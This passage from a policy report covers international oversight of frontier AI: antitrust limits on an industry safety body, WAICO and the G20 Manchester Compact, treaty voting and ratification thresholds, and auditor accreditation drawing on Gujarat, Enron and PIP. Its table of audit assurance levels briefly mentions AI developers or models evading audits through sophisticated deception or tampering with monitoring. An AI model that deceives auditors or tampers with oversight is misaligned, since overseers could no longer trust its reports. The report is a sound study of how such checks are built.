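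Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, and OpenAI had already asked for "legal certainty" for such cooperation in its blueprint. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems sufficient for sharing test methods, but it won't protect an agreement to slow down, because private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages even if regulators don't object.

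For the same reason, Trump's signature on the accord offers limited protection. It may suggest that federal enforcers will not act, as Connor Martin notes. But in 1940 oil companies argued before the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. They lost because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

FINRA faces much less risk from competition lawsuits, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that securities law can displace competition law where the SEC actively supervises the conduct. A statute that put a supervisor over the AI body could therefore make its penalties enforceable and protect its members from such lawsuits. SAFA, as planned, would have neither advantage in the United States, and European competition law would apply to it separately.

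### Making an American body international

INPO's history suggests how a national body can spread to other countries. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It has regional centres, the first of them in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, so no operator has to submit to a purely American organisation. Its members include Chinese operators. WANO is weaker than INPO because no single regulator or insurer backs it. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami wrecked three of the plant's reactors in 2011. Afterwards WANO made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency planning.

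An AI body could admit foreign developers in the same way, and France's Mistral AI would be an obvious candidate. But Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards, so they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. They would also give foreign testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a forum to comment.

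Mutual recognition would require less of other governments. Since 2007 the SEC has accepted foreign companies' accounts prepared under international standards without making them convert the figures to American standards. The European Union could similarly accept an audit by the AI body as evidence that a developer meets its EU duties, and the body could accept European audits in return. Either side could stop accepting the other's audits if the other's standards fell. This would spare developers duplicate tests, but it would include only countries that already have rules to compare.

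The body's standards would have the widest reach if regulators adopted them. The International Accounting Standards Board became powerful largely because the European Union required listed companies to use its standards from 2005. The EU still approves each standard and has left out parts that it disliked. A government that adopted AI standards in the same way would keep control of its own law, but companies in different countries might follow slightly different versions.

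None of these routes would easily bring in Chinese developers. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary safety commitments as Google and OpenAI at a summit in Seoul. Eight months later the United States put Zhipu on an export blacklist. Chinese and American members would also learn about weaknesses in each other's models, which neither government would like. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* describes even a deal between the two governments as extremely unlikely today.

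The threat of losing access to a market can sometimes overcome this. For years China refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove the companies from the exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. But those companies needed American investors, whereas a Chinese developer that gives its weights away can reach American users without an American listing, licence or sales office.

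Open weights also weaken the body's control over its own members. The body could test an open model before release. Afterwards, as Khan observes, the developer can't see how people use the model, so the developer has few incidents to report. If members delay their products for tests, some customers will switch to a free model from a developer outside the body. SAFA's founders did not expect to evaluate Meta or most open-model developers in the first round, and some people in the industry fear that its standards will become a barrier to those competitors. The body could recruit the companies that host open models and have them refuse any that had not passed its tests. People could still share copies privately, and if the hosts agreed with each other to turn a developer away, it could sue them for an illegal boycott.

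## Deciding which states belong and how they vote

An international overseer would miss most frontier models without the United States and China, but if its founders wait for both, it may never be established. They can admit every state that wants to join, only states with similar views, or only the few that host frontier developers. By December 2026, China had founded an organisation open to every state, while the United States wanted no new body. Britain wanted to work through the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union.

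### Everyone, a club or the hosts

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, argued for admitting every country. He said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern a technology that affects all of humanity, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Universal membership also makes an advisory body fairly easy to create. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, and the United States, which voted against, could not block it.

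The same arithmetic would cause trouble for a universal body with real powers. Most of the UN's 193 members train no frontier models, so they could vote for strict limits that would barely affect them. The states where those models are trained would probably ignore the vote or leave. Universal membership would also make secrecy harder. If inspectors found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the details might reach all 193 governments, including a few that might want the pathogen.

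A club can reach agreement faster because its members start with more similar positions. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, led the negotiation of its AI convention in roughly two years, but the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) describes trade-offs that the negotiators made to reach consensus. Nick Reiners, an analyst quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, thinks the convention's opt-in design makes it less binding than its signatories claim. Signatories were also slow to ratify it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, counted no ratifications by August 2026, almost two years after the convention opened for signature.

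Clubs can also put pressure on outsiders. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has only 40 members, but it publishes lists of countries anywhere with weak controls, and banks become wary of those countries. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being put on one of these lists, the "grey list", cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Nearly every country has promised to follow the task force's recommendations, although most had no vote on them.

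An AI club could list lax host states, much as existing lists name countries with weak money-laundering controls. Those lists work because most countries need access to banks in New York and London. But an AI club without the United States would be trying to shame the country that supplies much of its members' AI.

A group of host states would need few signatures to cover almost all frontier training. Its closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporting countries agreed in London on conditions for nuclear sales. The United States and the Soviet Union both took part despite the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

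Many developing countries came to see the suppliers as a cartel. They would have an even stronger case against a group of AI hosts, because the hosts would be writing rules for their own companies and could make those rules lenient. The rest of the world would bear part of the risk without a vote.

The founders can mix these types of membership. The IAEA is open to states in general, but 13 of the 35 seats on its Board usually go to states with advanced nuclear technology, either worldwide or within their region, and the full membership elects the other 22. An AI agency could reserve some seats for host states in the same way, which would give them a reason to stay without letting them decide everything.

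### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

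SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 states. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa, and by one Chinese estimate they cover nearly half of the world's land and population. India, Japan, the United States and every European Union member are not on the list.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, the organisation has only two organs, a Secretariat and a Council of all members, which makes the decisions. The organisation's functions are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build skills, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN and other organisations. It deals only with civilian AI.

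None of these functions gives WAICO power over frontier models, such as a right to inspect developers, demand tests or delay releases. One of its stated purposes is to address the risks of AI collectively, and Magliveras thinks it could in time produce binding principles without a further treaty. These would bind only members, and China is the only member with developers near the frontier. WAICO could therefore become a way for other countries to question Chinese developers, though nothing suggests that China founded it for that purpose.

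The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify (Xinhua). This low threshold lets the organisation open quickly, but Magliveras warns that it could start work with three members and be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

China's case for WAICO is mostly about fairness. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun argued in October that global governance cannot become more just until developing countries have more capacity and a stronger voice. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that Guo also defended every country's "digital sovereignty", including a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently. This appeals to governments that have no AI developers and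 think Western summits focus too much on risks from models they can barely afford to use. It also makes intrusive inspection harder to justify, because a host state could cite the same sovereignty to refuse inspectors.

States have various reasons for staying outside WAICO. Magliveras points out that the European Union already has binding rules of its own, and doubts that WAICO's promoters ever expected Western states to join. SESEC, which tracks Chinese standard-setting on behalf of European industry, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Most members have limited technology of their own, so SESEC leaves open whether they will shape the standards or simply adopt China's.

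Membership need not be a choice between camps. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, and their leaders signed the European-led call for an international institution in September. A government can want training and cheap models from China and also want inspections of American and Chinese developers. A later agency could recruit such governments without asking them to leave WAICO.

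### The American refusal

Before hosting a two-day G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina, which opened on 1 September 2026, the United States said it would ask the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that Washington was trying to prevent bodies that could write any rules, rather than offering rules it preferred. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video.

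The G20 normally adopts joint texts by consensus, so the hosts were well placed to keep any promise of a new body out of the innovation ministers' 2 September statement. Three weeks later, in the Security Council, Kratsios also opposed creating a new body.

The American argument has some merit. American representatives told a UN meeting in July that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). An international body is also harder to abolish than a national rule, and American officials would be only one voice among many in it. But the same government was asking the six companies in its September accord to hire external auditors and set minimum standards. It accepts that somebody should check frontier developers, but objects to other countries having a say in how this is done.

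Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing alone. In July the two governments were preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump. In the autumn Secretary of State Marco Rubio called technical-level conversations with China a work in progress, according to Mchunu's blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). Talks like these could lead to a small agreement between host states, but they don't mean that Washington has changed its mind about a multilateral body.

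### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States later in December and will hold it through 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that Britain's relationships with the United States, the European Union and China, and its AI Security Institute's expertise, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, rather than technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

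On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name and some content. The institute's two leaders had just warned in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably act as its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The proposed Manchester Compact asks governments to agree on four guardrails, which EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists:

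1. People can intervene when AI goes wrong.
2. Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
3. Somebody independent checks that models are safe.
4. Safeguards prevent misuse.

The institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Britain would then have about a year to turn them into an agreement. It has put this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could weaken Britain's negotiating position, since it will be asking other governments to accept checks that its own law doesn't yet require.

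The G20 is a sensible place to try. It is much smaller than the UN but includes the United States, China, India, the European Union and most of the other states with serious developers. It also has a record of setting up institutions. At the London summit in April 2009, hosted by Gordon Brown, leaders created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers in the financial system. The board was founded without a treaty and cannot compel anyone, but its members generally adopt the standards it promotes. Burnham hopes to follow that model, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Brown had the advantage of a crisis that was already costing every government at the summit a great deal of money.

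Enikos reports that Politico doubts Britain can reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions, technology companies' warnings and disagreements within its own government. Trump has called talk of existential danger from AI a "HOAX". *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes him as rejecting the global rules that Burnham wants, even as Britain announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. China already has its own organisation to promote, and may not want a British institute to examine its developers.

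American consent looks possible if the compact stays modest, because the four guardrails overlap with what the six companies accepted in the White House accord and a list of principles would create no new institution. The United States could sign it and leave every check to its own auditors, but that version would be close to what already exists. If Britain insists on independent checks by an international body, it will probably have to go ahead with a coalition of willing states. The other G20 leaders did something similar in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and they adopted a declaration anyway. But a declaration on frontier AI without the main host state would be much less useful than one on debt or development.

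The G20 has no charter, so the host has great influence over who attends. In November 2025, for example, Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit. A body that grew out of the G20 would need written membership rules for states to trust it with inspections.

### How members vote

Giving each state one vote is the simplest rule. WAICO's Council first seeks consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, or 26 of 38. If only those 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision, which is less than half the membership. China has no veto under these rules, although its money and its role as host will surely give it some influence.

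Voting of this kind can overrule a powerful state. In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let its staff name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected strongly but remained a member. The United States might be less willing to stay in an AI agency that outvoted it, because a decision against American developers would harm it much more than an embarrassing report about an ally harmed Russia.

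Consensus voting protects the host states by giving them a veto, but it gives every other member one too. The World Trade Organization (WTO) appoints its appeal judges by consensus. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. If an AI agency appointed its chief inspector by consensus, a single member could stop all inspections by blocking the appointment, without leaving the agency or breaking any rule.

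A formal veto at least gives only named states the power to block decisions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives one each to the United States and China. Neither government would accept binding limits that the other could change by gathering votes, so some protection of this kind may be needed for both to join. But the veto would also let each of them block findings against its own developers, as Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria.

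Weighted voting offers a compromise. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block those decisions alone but needs other members' votes to pass anything. For an AI body, computing power is an obvious basis for the weights. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters they identified, and China about 15 percent. These March 2025 figures are very rough because the clusters identified account for only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total.

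If votes simply followed those shares, the United States would win every vote by itself. Taking the square root of each share, as the mathematician Lionel Penrose suggested in 1946 for votes based on population, reduces the gap. Suppose the remaining 10 percent belongs to ten states with 1 percent each. The votes are then

√75 + √15 + 10 × √1 ≈ 8.7 + 3.9 + 10 = 22.5.

The United States has 38 percent of the votes, China 17 percent and the other ten states 44 percent. If a decision needs two-thirds, or about 15 votes, the United States can block it alone but China can't. Together they have 12.5 votes, so they need three of the other states to pass a decision. China would be unlikely to accept a formula that gives a veto only to its rival, so the negotiators would probably adjust it until both countries had a veto or neither did.

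The Montreal Protocol deals with a similar divide by requiring two majorities. When its parties vote to tighten a limit, the two-thirds in favor must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could require a majority of the host states and a majority of the other members. Neither group could then impose a rule on the other, though a single host state could no longer block one.

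Different decisions may also need different voting rules. The WTO usually decides by consensus, but its rulings in trade disputes stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. An AI agency could similarly let an inspector's adverse finding stand unless two-thirds of the members voted to overturn it, but require consensus to expand the agency's powers. The host states could then limit the agency's authority but could not easily suppress an adverse finding.

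### Observers and other non-members

States that can't or won't join may still take part as observers. The WAICO Council can give observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, according to SESEC. Observers can usually attend and speak but not vote. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports that Australia, Canada and Mexico helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention as observers. States outside Europe can also join that convention.

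Observer status would suit the United States if it didn't want to join the body, since its officials could follow the work and correct factual errors. But observers accept no inspections and pay no regular dues, so generous observer terms could persuade some states to stay outside. An AI agency could reduce this incentive by sharing general findings with observers and keeping details of dangerous capabilities for members that had accepted inspections.

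Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agency that tracked chips would want Taiwan as a member. But China treats Taiwan as part of its territory and keeps it out of UN bodies. Taiwan joined the WTO in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which avoided the question of whether it is a state. An AI treaty could admit "chip-producing territories" in a similar way. Otherwise the agency would have to deal directly with the chipmaker TSMC, or rely on American controls over the equipment TSMC uses.

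Developers could also take part without voting. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets companies join its technical groups, where they do much of the work on standards, while governments keep control of the treaties. A similar arrangement would give an AI agency access to expertise it couldn't afford to hire, but the agency would need to keep developers out of decisions about their own models.

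### When the treaty takes effect

Enough states must ratify a treaty before any of them can vote under it. The treaty on marine life in the high seas reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five, including three from Council members. Simple counts like these can bring a treaty into force without any of the states that matter most.

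The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 goes to the other extreme and enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Negotiators chose states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, so that no country with an obvious route to a bomb could stay outside. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing: India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 other states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force after thirty years. The rule gives each of the 44 a veto, including states that the negotiators had little reason to expect to agree. India objected to the clause in 1996 because it saw the requirement as an attempt to pressure it into joining.

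A rule based on shares needs no list of names. Suppose an AI treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications of states with 90 percent of frontier computing power. A state can block it alone if the rest of the world has less than the required share, which means that for a requirement *q*, a state has a veto when

its share > 100 − *q*.

If decisions require 90 percent of the vote, any state with more than 10 percent has a veto. On the estimates by Pilz and colleagues, only the United States, with 75 percent, and China, with 15 percent, would have one.

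| Required share | States that can block alone | Smallest group that can bring the treaty into force |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | The United States and China | The United States and China together |
| 80% | The United States | The United States and states with another 5% |
| 60% | The United States | The United States alone |

In the first row, the two countries reach exactly 90 percent and could put the treaty into force on their own. If their real total is 88 percent, they also need a few smaller hosts, which could ask for something in return if they acted together. In the last row, the United States could put the treaty into force alone, which would be absurd. The treaty should therefore also require a minimum number of states, perhaps 30.

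No sensible threshold removes the American veto. The threshold would have to fall to 25 percent of computing power, which would let the treaty begin with three-quarters of that power outside it. Western negotiators might be tempted to remove the Chinese veto by setting the threshold at 85 percent or below, but the United States would be unlikely to ratify a treaty that started without China, the state it most wants the treaty to restrain.

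The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how a share rule can give one state unexpected power. To take effect, the protocol had to be ratified by 55 states, including developed countries that produced at least 55 percent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 percent and Russia 17.4 percent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining developed countries accounted for 63.9 percent with Russia but only 46.5 percent without it, so Russia gained a veto. It ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

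AI shares would be harder to measure and easier to manipulate than emissions shares. American companies own data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, so each country's share depends on whether the treaty counts chips by location, owner or user. A country could also gain a veto by building a few very large data centres while others were still ratifying. Kyoto avoided this by fixing the shares at a past date. An AI treaty could do the same, but the date would have to be recent, and states would have to declare their chips honestly before accepting any inspection.

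Negotiators could also let the agency open before the limits take effect. Something similar happened by accident with the test-ban treaty. The treaty still needs ratification by some of the 44 required states, but a preparatory commission in Vienna has already built more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The commission cannot carry out on-site inspections, though, until the treaty is in force. An AI agency could open after 20 ratifications and start testing models and collecting incident reports from willing states. The limits on training would take effect only after the states with 90 percent of the computing power had ratified.

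## Accrediting the auditors

Each of the six companies in the White House accord is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but nobody has decided who qualifies. An international overseer would face the same question in every country where it relied on outside auditors. If its members can't trust a report from an auditor they didn't choose, each will want to examine every developer for itself.

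### How the chain of trust works

Suppose a laboratory in Kenya tests fish for pesticides, and a buyer in Germany wants to rely on the result. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, lists what a competent laboratory needs, such as trained staff, calibrated instruments and methods that it has shown to work. Kenya's national accreditation body sends experts to check that the laboratory meets the standard for that kind of test. The accreditation body must itself follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditors from other countries visit to check that it does. If it passes, it can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation started this arrangement in 2001, and it covers more than 100 accreditation bodies. The arrangement doesn't bind governments, so a regulator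 can still refuse a foreign test.

This system already includes one frontier developer, Anthropic, which announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An American accreditation body had approved Schellman for the work. The standard covers a company's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, but it sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a developer could hold the certificate and still release a model that helps a novice make a pathogen.

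Gadinis thinks a written standard for frontier developers is missing, and asks what California's newly regulated auditors will inspect them against. Until such a standard exists, auditors can check whether a developer keeps its own promises, but this rewards developers that promise the least.

### What the accreditor has to decide

Qualifications on paper are a poor test of an auditor's competence. An accreditor could instead give each candidate a model with a planted flaw, such as a hidden dangerous ability, and see who finds it. Accredited laboratories already take similar tests, in which several analyse the same sample and compare results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A group that knows about biological weapons would not also have to know about data-centre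 security, because a lead auditor would combine the specialists' work and take responsibility for all of it.

The rules on conflicts of interest are harder to apply in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require a gap before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor, and keep auditing separate from consulting. They also want auditors not to depend on a single client. In other fields the usual limit is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six companies, and earned the same from each, would get

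100 ÷ 6 ≈ 16.7 percent

of its income from each and break even the looser limit. It would need seven equal clients to meet the 15 percent limit and ten to meet the other. The big accounting firms would pass easily, but they may sell consulting to the same developers. An accreditor will probably have to accept a higher limit at first and publish each auditor's main clients. Many of the best experts also own shares in a developer or have recently left one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as technical subcontractors, but not lead an audit.

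Some findings, such as those on nuclear or biological weapons, will be secret, so some auditors will need security clearance. Only governments grant it, which gives the host state a veto over who sees the most serious results. The IAEA has a related problem because states may reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. An AI accreditor could limit the host state's veto by requiring clearance only for a secret annex to the report, and by capping the number of auditors that a state may refuse without giving reasons.

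The accreditor also has to say what auditors must publish. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, its level of confidence, anything the auditor left out and why, and any reservations. The developer's board would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one. If the developer shortens the report, the auditor should at least have to confirm that the cuts don't change the conclusion.

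Accredited auditors need regular re-inspection. Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation lasts at most five years, with a visit at least every two years. That is slow for AI, where an auditor's methods could be out of date within months. An accreditor could instead watch part of a real audit each year and repeat some of its tests. The accreditor also needs grounds for removing an auditor. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's list, which includes false statements in reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

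### AVERI's four levels of assurance

A clean audit report after three weeks of testing is much weaker evidence than one after a year inside the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

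| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't lying | Problems outside the sample, and secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
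| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring tools work | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Very little | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. A strict treaty would thus depend on a kind of audit that nobody could perform when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper. Both later dates depend on large investments starting soon.

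At every level, they want auditors to relate their findings to the whole company. An audit can correctly pass a public chatbot and miss a riskier model that only the developer's staff use. An audit limited to released products would not have covered the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An accreditor could refuse to let auditors put its name on a company-wide conclusion based on one product.

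The levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how safe the developer is. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are bad. The public may still read a higher number as a better grade, much as investors often assume that a clean financial audit rules out fraud.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

| Who chooses | Example | Advantage | Danger |
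|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Illinois's law on AI audits | The developer trusts the auditor with its secrets | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| A committee of the board | American listed companies since 2002 | The auditor can criticise managers more freely | Directors may side with the managers |
| A regulator | Britain's financial regulator, which can appoint a reviewer and bill the firm | The auditor has no reason to please the developer | The government may favour auditors that suit its politics |
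| Nobody: random assignment, with pay from a common pool | The Gujarat experiment | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | It needs enough good auditors, and the developer may distrust the one it gets |

The best evidence on random assignment comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. Each audit team needed certain technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors never took all the measurements.

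The sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to be audited. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
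4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the better half 52,500.

The average fee stayed the same in the second year, since 0.25 × 35,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.5 × 52,500 = 45,000.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were often false. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, the auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, whereas the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant in compliance. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants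 under the new ones. Average pollution at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on each other. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Gujarat wrote random assignment into its rules in 2015.

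The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to factory emissions. The warning about price probably does too. If AVERI's estimates are roughly right, a developer that pays $50,000 for a full audit is getting an auditor's signature without the work a full audit requires.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to apply to AI. Engineers could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then, and much of an AI audit depends on judgement. An accreditor could require developers to keep a frozen copy of each version that an auditor tests, so that the tests, at least, could be repeated.

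Random checks also work worse when there are few audits. If inspectors recheck one audit in five, an auditor who falsifies *n* audits has a

1 − 0.8ⁿ

chance of facing at least one recheck. That is 96 percent for a Gujarat team with the maximum of 15 plants, but only 49 percent for an AI auditor with three developers. With so few frontier developers, the accreditor could afford to recheck part of every audit.

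Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, so a plant that distrusted one could expect a different one next time. AI developers would have far fewer auditors to draw from and much more valuable secrets to lose. A workable version might pick at random from a short list of vetted auditors and let the developer strike off one name. The Gujarat plants also cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. Under the White House accord, an honest report that a model was dangerous would not expose its developer to any such penalty.

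Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit, but the accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

### Enron's auditor and the PIP implants

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Early the next year, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When one of the firm's technical experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took the expert off the account.

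American accounting firms used to review one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review just after Enron went bankrupt. In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation under the SEC. It registers audit firms, inspects the largest every year and most others at least every three years, and can fine or expel them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

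Under the reform, companies still pay their own auditors, although a board committee now hires them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The results are mixed. In 2023 the overseer's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately choose risky audits to review.

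A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, the firm had lost its clients. Its collapse left four large accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled, and many observers thought they did so because they feared being left with three. An AI accreditor with only a handful of auditors would find it even harder to expel one.

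The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. At least 300,000 women received PIP implants. European law leaves approval of such products to private certifiers, whom the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. According to the European Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them. It never checked the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the implants it sold. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing.

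TÜV said PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the product unless they had evidence of a problem, although a French appeal court later found TÜV negligent. AVERI's two lower levels have the same weakness, because the auditor assumes the company isn't lying. The closest equivalent to PIP's gel purchases is a developer's record of computing power, which an auditor could compare with the developer's declared training runs.

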